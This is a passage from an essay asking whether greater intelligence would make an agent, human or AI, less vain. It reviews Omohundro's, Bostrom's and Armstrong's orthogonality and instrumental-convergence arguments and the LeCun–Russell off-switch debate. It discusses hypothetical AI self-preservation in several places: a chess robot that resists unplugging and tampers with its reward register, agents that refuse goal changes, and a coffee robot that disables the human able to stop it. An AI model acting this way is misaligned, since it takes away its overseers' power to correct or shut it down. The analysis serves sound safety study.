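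Ruth could do the same. At present, if she stays late because she likes the director to see her, she may have to admit it to herself. A more intelligent Ruth could justify staying late by pointing to her son's university fees, the example she sets him and her duty to the junior staff. These reasons might all be true, which would make them hard to give up. Her intelligence would then protect her love of status from criticism, much as cleverness, for Aristotle, helps a man achieve bad goals as efficiently as good ones.

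If clever people generally reasoned in this way, they should be worse than others at seeing an opponent's side and admitting ignorance. Both count towards the score in Grossmann's interviews, which has a correlation of 0.05 with intelligence (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.11), so clever people are neither noticeably worse nor much better. But the interviews concern strangers' quarrels, in which participants have nothing of their own to defend. On the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which covers a real conflict with a friend, the correlation is −0.10. Franklin would predict a negative correlation, but the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.06, and people report their own fairness. In a better test, independent raters would mark how people of different ability argue about decisions in which they have something to lose.

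Success may also make people less wise. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, compared people of different social classes in an online survey of 2,145 people and a laboratory study of 299. Those of higher class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with other people, even when the researchers controlled for fluid ability and acquired knowledge. If moving into a higher class makes people less attentive to the other side of a dispute, intelligence could indirectly damage their judgement by helping them move up.

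If so, Ruth might understand her rival Tom less well once she had the job they both wanted. This is far from certain, because in the random sample of Americans, people with more education and more prestigious jobs reasoned slightly more wisely than the rest. Neither comparison measured the same people before and after a promotion.

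## The orthogonality thesis, 2008 to 2013

The people in these studies had bodies, parents and neighbours, and had learned as children to care what others thought of them, but an artificial agent might have no such history. Between 2008 and 2013, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what such an agent would want if it were very good at achieving its goals. They were mainly worried that a powerful machine might do harm, but their arguments also apply to vanity.

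### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still be dangerous. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.

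A robot whose only goal is to win chess games would try to improve itself, because a better search algorithm would help it win more games from then on. It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't win games while unplugged. It might rob a bank to pay for chess books and tutors, because nothing in its goal counts against theft. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess.

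The chess robot does not want anyone's admiration, but the talk does deal with gratification. Experimenters once put wires into the pleasure centres of rats, which then kept pressing a button for the current and refused food and sex. Some people fear that AI systems will do something similar. Omohundro thinks this depends on exactly what the goal refers to. The chess robot has a register that counts its wins. A robot whose goal is to make that number as large as possible can stop playing chess and just increase the number, but a false count is useless to a robot whose goal is to win actual games. Greater intelligence would presumably help the first robot find a way into its register sooner, and help the second see sooner that tampering wins no games.

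Omohundro also expects intelligent systems to make their desires consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles and never end up better off by her own standards. Competitors can exploit weaknesses like this, so a system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove them first. In the limit, it would maximise expected utility. It would give every outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

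*AI prediction case study 5*, a later analysis, tests this argument on people. If AI systems could have any motivation that a human has, humans should show the same drives, but they mostly don't. They are not expected utility maximisers, they don't often try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. Omohundro mentions that Americans and others were spending $8 billion a year on self-improvement, and he could add that nobody can yet rewrite their own brain. But the analysis seems right to say that his conclusion needs further assumptions about how engineers build the system.

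### Bostrom's two axes

Bostrom adopted Omohundro's idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most adults, for example, fill in a tax return because the trouble caused by not doing so would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom begins his paper by warning against expecting other minds to resemble ours. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem to have had very different personalities, but their minds were similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom allows that an intelligent alien from a social species might share some of our motives because it too had evolved, perhaps even a concern with reputation and appearance. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things, and its only final goal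 might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense can serve any goal, so Ruth could use the same planning skills to take over the accounts department or to run a soup kitchen. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, so an agent can move along one without changing its position on the other. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

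He says "more or less" because he recognises a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, or the processing power to connect its goals with its decisions. Without that connection, it is doubtful that the system has those goals at all. Finally, a mind that can modify itself may move on the graph. For example, an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

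The exceptions about memory and processing power rule out only unintelligent agents with complex goals. They probably set a minimum level of intelligence for vanity, because an agent that wants admiration needs some idea of what other minds think, but they don't set a maximum. The exception for minds that want to be stupid is relevant to status only if the agent's admirers value stupidity.

### If Hume was wrong

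Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone supports the thesis, because it answers the objection that any sufficiently intelligent agent would form certain beliefs and that those beliefs would give it certain motives. If Hume was right, an agent could realise that admiration is worthless and still want it. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he gives three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate.

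One reply is that another desire could be stronger. Ruth's new belief might make her want to live without admiration while her old love of it was still strong enough to decide everything she did. This reply defends the prediction about her behaviour better than it defends the thesis. If it is right, every sufficiently intelligent agent would still have one desire in common, so an agent that wanted only admiration could not be that intelligent. But an agent that wanted admiration a thousand times more than anything else could be, and it would treat its rivals in almost the same way.

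Alternatively, an extremely intelligent agent might never form the belief. Bostrom applies this to morality too. Even if there are objective moral facts, and even if fully understanding them would move anyone to act on them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. Such an agent would resemble Parfit's man, who can plan superbly while ignoring pain on future Tuesdays. This seems the best of the three replies. Ruth could become excellent at predicting what her colleagues will admire without ever asking whether their admiration is worth having. But the reply depends on the narrow definition of intelligence, and critics who think that any deep understanding of the world brings good judgement about value will not accept it.

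Finally, Bostrom suggests that engineers might build a powerful system so unlike a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Motivating beliefs could not change its behaviour because it would not have any. It is less clear in what sense such a system would have a final goal. We would probably have to infer the goal from the results the system kept producing despite obstacles. The suggestion widens the range of possible machines, but it does not help with Ruth, who has beliefs and desires.

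### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: continuing to exist, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that these are useful. Greater intelligence can therefore give an agent many new desires, as long as they are for means to its final goals.

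Bostrom qualifies most of the list. He says extra intelligence is not worth having if gaining it takes too many resources, or if the agent can rely on good advisers. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain.

The most important item for Ruth is the protection of final goals. Suppose someone offers to make Omohundro's chess robot care about checkers as well. It will win 100 games of chess if it refuses, or 60 games of chess and 50 of checkers if it accepts. Once it had the new goal, it would value all 110 wins. But it cares only about chess when it makes the decision, so it refuses because accepting would mean 40 fewer chess wins.

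Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined this argument formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) reports that the agent in the 2016 paper keeps its goals as long as it foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges possible futures by its current utility function. The 2020 paper adds that Everitt and colleagues also assumed the agent decides perfectly and knows its environment perfectly. A real agent could fall short of either, and could accidentally damage its goals while trying to improve its software.

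The argument also applies to a desire for admiration. Suppose a doctor offers Ruth a treatment that would make her indifferent to admiration. She wouldn't miss it afterwards, but she can see beforehand that she would probably get less of it if she stopped caring about it. If admiration were all she wanted, she would refuse, and a more intelligent Ruth would be better at spotting and avoiding anything else that might remove this desire. But Ruth also wants evenings with her son, and she might accept the treatment for the sake of those.

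Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may have reason to change its final goals after all.

The first is social signalling. If others can see what an agent wants, it may do better by wanting something else. Potential partners might refuse to deal with an agent that would break its promises whenever it benefited from doing so. The agent could reassure them by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake and letting them verify this. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another version, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and shows this to its enemies to deter them.

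Signalling could give even someone who loves status a reason to stop wanting it, since people lose respect for those who are visibly ambitious. If the accounts staff could read Ruth's mind, her best way to win their respect might be to replace her love of respect with a love of accountancy. She would make the change to gain status, but afterwards she would no longer care about status. Since the staff can't read her mind, hiding her ambition is much easier than changing what she wants.

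Other people may also have preferences about what an agent wants. A mother may want her son to love music for its own sake, and he might try to develop that love to please her. Bostrom adds that an agent could change its goals to frustrate such a preference.

An agent may have goals about its own goals, such as a final goal of becoming someone moved by compassion. This comes closest to what people have in mind when they expect intelligence to cure vanity. If Ruth is ashamed of how much she likes applause and wants to stop liking it, more intelligence could help her find a way, but she would be using it to get something she already wanted. If she were happy to be vain, she would use it differently.

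The last situation arises when part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision. Deleting that part then makes sense. For example, a space probe that would never meet anyone again could delete a complex desire for applause and use the memory for navigation.

Omohundro adds cases in which the agent is in trouble. A very poor system might accept payment to start caring about a marketer's products. A defeated military system would give up some of its goals and keep the rest rather than let the victors destroy it, and a criminal one might accept law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. In all of these examples, the agent gives up a goal to serve other goals it already has or to save part of the original one, not because it discovers that the goal was never worth pursuing.

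Bostrom says that people, unlike these agents, often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If Ruth is unsure whether she wants respect or only reassurance, she can hardly protect the right goal.

### Status and the gathering of resources

Bostrom mentions status when he discusses why people usually try to get far more than their biological needs require. Some of this is for comfort, but he thinks much of it is for social purposes. People accumulate and display wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence.

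Bostrom calls it entirely unwarranted to infer that a superintelligence without rivals would live modestly because it had nobody to impress. On that view, it might want only enough hardware to run its own mind, perhaps with some virtual reality for entertainment. But with advanced technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted. Whatever its final goal, it could use them to think faster and for longer, make backup copies and build defences. Getting them would also become much easier once it could launch a single probe that built copies of itself from the materials it found.

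Even a tiny goal might lead to endless accumulation of resources. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that they all meet the specification. It could use more resources to check, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it will continue.

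Acquiring resources is therefore poor evidence that a machine wants status. A person who buys a fourth yacht probably hopes that someone will see it, but an agent that acquires resources to recount its paperclips doesn't need an audience. Bostrom doesn't include status in his list of convergent instrumental goals. He mainly considers an agent without rivals, which has no use for anyone's respect. He says that the strategic considerations for agents that may face powerful rivals are more complicated and not fully understood.

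Bostrom describes one way a machine could acquire human vanity. A detailed digital copy of someone's brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them after engineers made it superintelligent. The case is close to Ruth's, since it starts with a human being and adds intelligence. He is cautious about it because copying or later upgrades could easily corrupt the person's values.

Bostrom concludes that we cannot simply assume that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as humility or the renunciation of material acquisitiveness. Its designers might manage to give it those values, but it would be just as possible, and probably easier, to build one whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi. Such a machine might cooperate with people for as long as this helped it calculate. Bostrom says its behaviour would instantly take a sinister turn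 if it came to expect that destroying them would let it calculate more digits. Modesty that an agent adopts as a means to another goal would be equally unreliable, since the agent would drop it once it stopped serving that goal.

The argument also doesn't support the opposite assumption, that a superintelligence would crave status. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, take the thesis to imply that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system becomes smarter. That goes a little too far. If every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, beneficial goals need not emerge, but some method of building AI might still produce them nearly every time. Bostrom made much the same case in his 2014 book, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) found little difference between the book's arguments and the article's.

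### Armstrong's narrower claim

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a restricted version of the thesis against writers who thought that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, and against online criticism such as *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). He begins with a list of famous scientists, in which he calls Darwin very humanitarian, Edison commercially belligerent and Newton vindictive. He handpicked the list, and says only that it hints that intelligence and goals are independent.

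Armstrong then concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. His examples include "I want to be much less efficient!" and the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be much less efficient. The second is a desire for status that a highly intelligent agent would supposedly find hard to keep, though it might manage by playing dumb. He excludes all such goals, as well as goals too complex to be workable, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time it wants to check it.

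Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal other than those he excludes. This is narrower than Bostrom's thesis, both because of the exclusions and because Armstrong considers only which agents are possible and doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. For agents that people could build, he argues for the still weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. His argument has three steps.

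The first step uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible. Armstrong says that we can attach a reward to any measurable goal, and AIXI will then pursue that goal better than any other agent could, apart from a bounded difference. No computer can run AIXI. But suppose an agent with AIXI's powers tried to design a smaller agent that had the same goal and could exist in our world. If it would succeed, then an efficient agent with that goal is physically possible. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to say that a whole society would also fail to design one, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.

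AIXI is an awkward example because it pursues reward. If it could seize control of the reward signal, it might ignore the goal the signal was meant to measure, like a chess robot that pursues only a high number in its register. Armstrong mentions that measuring goals raises subtle problems but sets them aside. His other example avoids the problem of seizing the reward signal. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it, whatever that agent is trying to do.

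The second step concerns machines about as capable as people. If engineers give an AI an explicit utility function, they can replace it with any other, and the thesis is trivially true. Many designs don't have one, so Armstrong looks for other arguments. People have had an enormous range of goals, and a digital copy of a person would have that person's goals. This is enough to show that a human-level machine could love status, because many people do.

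Armstrong widens the range further by turning instrumental goals into final ones. A man held at gunpoint will put all his ability into filling in forms if the gunman demands it, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and his victim in a single program, which would then be an intelligent system devoted to filling in forms. It is debatable whether this would be the system's final goal, since the part that does the thinking still only wants to survive. Armstrong replies that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes take their captors' side. That may happen in some cases, but Armstrong himself mentions employees who write long, emotional press releases they don't agree with, and presumably many of them never come to agree.

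**Superhuman machines.** Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because the process of building one might rule out some goals. He distinguishes the claim that certain goals would be unreachable from the bolder claim that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Against the bolder claim, he repeats an online commentator's question: how good would a chess computer have to be before it started feeding the hungry? Designers would also want their machine to keep the goal they gave it, so the bolder claim requires nearly all of them to fail, even if they knew about the danger and worked to prevent it. And if designers do lose control of their machines' goals, it is hard to see why those goals should converge instead of varying widely.

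Armstrong's most persuasive argument concerns an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose that engineers connect one to a human-level AI that wants applause. The AI asks the Oracle what would result from each action it is considering, then chooses the one that would bring the most applause. The combined system is vain and, Armstrong says, superintelligent. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible must also deny that an Oracle could be built, yet every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. The combined system may be less capable than he suggests, since the human-level AI can ask only about plans it has thought of. It could ask the Oracle to suggest plans, but then the Oracle would be doing the planning.

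He also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that supervises a superintelligence and keeps it working towards their goal. He admits that this would fail if the superintelligence were clever enough to trick any committee.

If Armstrong is right, a brilliant agent could love status. He does not claim to know what would happen to Ruth if she became brilliant. His remarks about designers come closest to addressing her case, because an agent that improved its own intelligence would also try to keep its goals. But Ruth woke up with her new mind rather than designing it.

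### A planner whose goals stay the same

An agent can change its behaviour completely while keeping the same goals. Armstrong notes that an AI that was accumulating power would stop if it found a better way to achieve its goals. Such a change could be mistaken for a change in goals.

Imagine a planner that wants two things for their own sake, status and knowledge. It gives status a weight of 0.6 and knowledge a weight of 0.4, and these weights never change. It scores each plan by the formula

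value = 0.6 × status + 0.4 × knowledge

and chooses the plan with the highest score. Greater intelligence only lets it think of more plans.

| Plan | Status | Knowledge | Value | Who thinks of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boasting | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | Weak, better and best planner |
| Study | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | Weak, better and best planner |
| Intrigue | 14 | 0 | 8.4 | Better and best planner |
| Secluded research | 3 | 20 | 9.8 | Best planner only |

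At first the agent is a weak planner and can think only of boasting and studying, so it studies. An observer would take it for a modest scholar. When it becomes more intelligent, it also thinks of scheming against its colleagues. It does this instead of studying, and the observer decides that intelligence has corrupted it. After another improvement, it thinks of a research project it can do alone in the country. It gives up scheming and accepts 3 units of status instead of 14. It seems to have outgrown ambition, but it cares about status exactly as much as it did at the start.

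The order of these changes depends only on which plans exist. If the best plan had been a grander intrigue, the most intelligent version of the planner would have looked the most ambitious. So the example gives no reason to expect greater intelligence to generally make agents seem more or less humble.

Armstrong's informal test for whether an agent has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If an agent ends up making ice cream in all circumstances, we can assume it wants ice cream. The test would be hard to apply here, because the planner ends up with 2, 14 and then 3 units of status, and with 6, 0 and then 20 units of knowledge. It always chooses the highest-scoring plan it can find, but an observer can't see the scores.

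An observer who knew the options could infer a little more. Let w be the weight on status and 1 − w the weight on knowledge. The planner prefers research to intrigue whenever 3w + 20(1 − w) is greater than 14w, which holds for any w below about 0.65. Its move to the country is therefore as consistent with a weight of zero as with a weight of 0.6. When it earlier chose intrigue over study, its weight on status must have been above one third, but the weight could have fallen to zero before the move.

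To find out, the observer could offer the planner a better intrigue. An intrigue that brought 17 units of status and no knowledge would have a value of 10.2, more than 9.8, so the planner would leave the country and start scheming again. A planner that had really stopped caring about status would stay with its research, however much status the intrigue offered.

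## Where a drive for status comes from, 2015 to 2026

The planner was imaginary, and its weight of 0.6 for status was made up for the example. Psychologists disagree about where people's concern for status comes from. Some think people naturally want respect for its own sake. Others think they want it for what it brings, such as friends or influence. Ruth's response to becoming more intelligent would depend on which is true of her. The dispute is also relevant to what a machine would want.

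### Four tests for a fundamental motive

In their 2015 review, Anderson and colleagues asked whether the desire for status is a fundamental motive or just a preference, like a child's wish for ice cream. They took four criteria from earlier theories. Whether people satisfy a fundamental motive must affect their long-term health and happiness. The motive must produce many kinds of behaviour in many settings. It must not derive from another motive, the way the wish for ice cream derives from hunger. It must also operate in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though its strength can vary from person to person. They turned these criteria into nine predictions and checked them against existing studies.

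Much evidence supports the first criterion. In studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people with more status in their group reported greater well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that feeling respected was associated with well-being in every region. Low status is also associated with illness. Researchers exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those with lower standing in their community were more likely to develop an infection.

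In many of the health studies, people place themselves on a ladder that represents their community. A depressed person may put herself too low, which would link low rank with depression even if low rank did no harm. In a study of schoolchildren, classmates rated one another, which avoided this problem, and low status was still linked to depression.

The evidence for the second criterion is also strong. Of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title. File clerks, for example, preferred to be called "data storage specialists". People also react strongly when they might look incompetent. A meta-analysis of 208 studies found that tasks on which others might judge people badly raised cortisol, a stress hormone, more than three times as much as tasks without an audience or judge.

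The third criterion matters most for Ruth, because a derived desire can disappear when its purpose does. Anderson and colleagues tested only one rival explanation in detail, that people seek status because they want others to like and accept them. They have a good case against it. In one set of experiments, researchers gave people false reports of how many members of their group had chosen them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Being told they had been chosen as leader raised people's self-esteem even after the researchers allowed for how accepted they felt. People who care about status also avoid asking for help, although asking can make others like them more.

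None of this rules out the view that people want status because it brings influence and resources. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that respected people get more say in joint decisions and better access to scarce goods. In the study from their review that comes closest to testing this view, people in five countries gave up money for applause. Applause brings no influence or resources by itself, so they may well have wanted it for its own sake. But people who have learned over a lifetime that good things follow applause might still want it when it brings no benefit.

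The fourth criterion does not show whether people are born wanting status either. The studies suggest that people care about status in very different cultures, though Anderson and colleagues admit that such research is scarce. They expected this result because status helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. For readers who distrust evolutionary arguments, they added that societies everywhere reward people who have status. If this second reason is right, nearly everyone would come to want status even if nobody were born wanting it.

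One finding in the review also counts against the common idea that clever people might care less about status because they already have plenty. Experimenters told some participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more than the others about whether their opponent respected them. If real success has the same effect, Ruth might become more intelligent, win more respect and want it more than before.

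### Elephants, orangutans and coffee

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that a drive for dominance comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but it does not determine the goal. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank. Other animals use horns for that, but horns don't create the wish to fight. LeCun and Zador argue that because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they had no need to develop a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals we give them.

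LeCun and Zador support this with examples from two of the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

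The elephants are the better example. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence cannot explain why only the males fight for rank. This doesn't show that testosterone is the cause, since the males also have more to gain from winning. The remark about people is weak because the smartest people are rare in almost any large group, and ability has a slightly positive correlation with dominance.

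These cases show that an agent can be intelligent without having a drive to dominate. But such an agent might still seek power over others as a means to something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in reply to LeCun on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Seeking power for this reason is an example of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

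Russell imagines a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1, that the human will stop the robot with probability p, and that pressing the button costs the robot c. Then

value of leaving the button alone = 1 − p

value of pressing it = 1 − c

The robot presses the button whenever p is greater than c. In Russell's version, pressing it has no downside, so even a tiny risk of being switched off is enough. He points out that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

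LeCun and Zador answered, in effect, that c would not be zero. Zador said people would retaliate. LeCun said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that they could add new ones when problems appeared. If the robot runs a 2% risk of being switched off and would lose half the value of the coffee by pressing the button, it will leave the button alone. But a more intelligent robot might find a way to avoid retaliation, or a plan the safeguards did not cover. Zador suggested that a powerful enough robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that people want to prevent that too.

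The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can make a machine's objective match what they want, which he found unclear. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thinks both sides missed the main question, which is how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell's robot shows that seeking power can be optimal without any drive for it. We would need to know more about real objectives and environments to say how often it is optimal.

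LeCun also argued in the debate that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would dominate one another. That doesn't follow, because an animal that lives alone has little use for power over others, and even a very intelligent orangutan might not seek it. An instrumental goal can also be very strong, as it is for Armstrong's form-filler at gunpoint. LeCun argued more convincingly that an instrumental goal ends when its purpose does. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

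LeCun later repeated the main claim to the Financial Times, saying that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even among humans, according to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*. He has also compared future AI systems to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the job. Critics answered that people kill the ants in their kitchen without any instinct for killing ants, and that many dictators began as trusted subordinates. The staff comparison supports LeCun only if the staff's goals never conflict with the boss's. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", so he does not expect intelligence alone to produce good behaviour.

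Russell's coffee-fetching robot seeks control but doesn't care what people think of it. A machine without social drives would want people's respect only when that helped it achieve its goal, for instance if it needed their approval to buy coffee.

### Byrnes on compassion and admiration

If people do have an inborn desire for admiration, their genes must make them enjoy it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into two systems. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and acquires all of a person's concepts during her life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It makes eating pleasant when a person is hungry and makes pain unpleasant, which determines what the Learning Subsystem tries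 to bring about.

Suppose Ruth hears that the director has praised her to her rival, Tom. She understands this using concepts she learned, such as "director" and "praise". Her genes could not specify in advance which pattern of activity in her cortex would represent each concept. Yet the news reaches a system that her genes did build, and she feels good. Byrnes thinks this happens in several steps.

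1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and human movement. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. Other parts of the brain learn which thoughts go with this signal, so that thinking about the director can switch it on when he isn't there. People who fear spiders learn in a similar way to feel nervous when someone mentions one.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws Ruth's attention away from her own bodily feelings. Any feeling that her cortex represents at that moment is likely to be one she associates with the director.
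4. Her brain has already learned from her own experience which of these representations go with pleasure. It applies the same lesson to him, and her steering system registers that he seems pleased.
5. If she regards him as a friend, his pleasure feels good to her. If she regards him as an enemy, it feels bad.

Step 3 requires less than what people usually mean by empathy. Ruth only needs a learned association between the director's smile and feeling pleased, and she doesn't have to imagine life from his point of view.

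Byrnes adds that the reaction is stronger when more seems to be at stake. A simplified version of his proposal is

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's pleasure

Suppose Ruth feels equally friendly towards the director and a neighbour, scored at 0.5 for each. The director matters four times as much to her career, so his importance is 4 and the neighbour's is 1. If both are pleased by 1, multiplying the three numbers makes the director's pleasure worth 2 to her and the neighbour's 0.5. If a rival with a friendliness of −0.5 and an importance of 2 were equally pleased, she would feel worse by 1. Byrnes doubts that the real relation is simple multiplication, but the example shows how one circuit could produce both compassion and spite.

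The same circuit also produces a desire for admiration. It responds strongly when somebody looks Ruth in the eye or says hello to her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. So she learns to enjoy other people's pleasure especially when she is the cause of it. Besides wanting the director to be happy out of compassion, she wants him to be happy when he thinks of her.

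Hume, who also traced the love of fame to shared feelings, thought people care most about approval from those they respect. Byrnes used to hold a similar view, but he now thinks how much people care about someone's approval depends on how important the encounter feels. If he is right, Ruth could crave a compliment from a director she considers mediocre.

In Byrnes's theory, the most compassionate people need not be the ones who most crave admiration, because people differ in which events they react to strongly. Someone who hardly notices a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want admiration. Someone who notices distant voices but finds eye contact overwhelming, as Byrnes thinks many autistic people do, will mostly learn compassion and spite.

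Researchers could test this part of the theory by measuring how much people's pupils widen when somebody looks at them and when they overhear somebody. They could then check whether the difference predicts how much a person wants admiration. Byrnes notes that pupils track arousal to within about a second, which may be fast enough for this test.

The theory also covers dominance. In an earlier essay, *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes suggested that people have a drive to feel liked or admired and a separate drive to feel feared, and that either can make them seek a leading position. He suggested that they have no inborn drive to lead as such. He says both drives are much stronger in some people than in others.

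All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain and the first two steps, fairly confident about the next two, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite, which he calls oversimplified at best. Nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. Some of the animal evidence may also have simpler explanations. For example, rats that help other rats may only be responding to a happy squeak.

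In a follow-up, *Social drives 2*, Byrnes calls the pleasure of being liked or admired "Approval Reward" and uses it to explain why people follow and enforce social rules. A reader objected that this could explain why people are honest when others approve of honesty, but not why anyone first punished liars. Byrnes replied that people get angry at those who make their lives worse, and that everyone learns to read this anger as a sign of what a person values. If Carol admires Doris, who loves honesty, Carol can show that she shares this value by getting angry at a liar. On his account, an inborn reward can therefore produce behaviour that people must learn and that may look quite unlike seeking praise.

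*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the latest version of the paper, is a preprint from May 2026 that Byrnes still calls a sketch. It combines ideas with some support from neuroscience, such as learning in the amygdala, but support for the individual ideas isn't yet evidence that they work together as he describes.

### Respect as something people learn to want

A person might also come to want status without any special circuit for it. Suppose Ruth was born wanting food, comfort and play. At school she found that when other children looked up to her, they let her choose the game and saved her a seat. Anyone who can learn what leads to what would start trying to win respect. She might later want it even when it brought her nothing else. Mill described this process in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, where he says that people come to want fame and power for their own sake because these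 help them get so many other things.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment from early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. Approval can shape behaviour whether it is rewarding from birth or becomes rewarding because good things follow it. Psychologists have a similar dispute about social rules. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes says the standard view is that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules, and defends a cultural explanation instead.

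Differences between people may favour the inborn account. If respect is useful to nearly everyone, its usefulness does not easily explain why some people care about it so much more than others raised in the same town. Byrnes generally attributes personality differences within a culture to the strength of inborn drives, mainly because such differences are partly heritable. But genes could also work through learning. A naturally quick or good-looking child gets more out of trying to impress people, and so may learn to try more often.

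The two accounts could both be true. Babies might enjoy a friendly face from birth and learn only later that a reputation is worth having. An adult's desire for status would then be partly inborn and partly learned, and more intelligence might affect the two parts differently.

### What more intelligence would do

Suppose Ruth's learning system improved and the rest of her brain stayed the same. On Byrnes's account, she would still enjoy admiration, because her steering system would still reward it. She would be better at working out what people thought of her, so she could enjoy or suffer from more of their opinions. She might lose interest in the director's approval if she became so capable that he could no longer help or harm her. Meetings with him would then feel less important, and she would probably start to care about somebody else's opinion. If nobody could affect her life, the drive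 might have much less to respond to, though Byrnes does not discuss this case.

If the desire is an inborn end, as Anderson and colleagues believe, we would similarly expect Ruth to keep wanting respect and get better at winning it. People already adapt their methods to what others value. In one study that Anderson and colleagues review, Americans who wanted their supervisor's respect tried to look competent, while people in Latin American countries tried to look warm. A more intelligent Ruth would notice such differences sooner.

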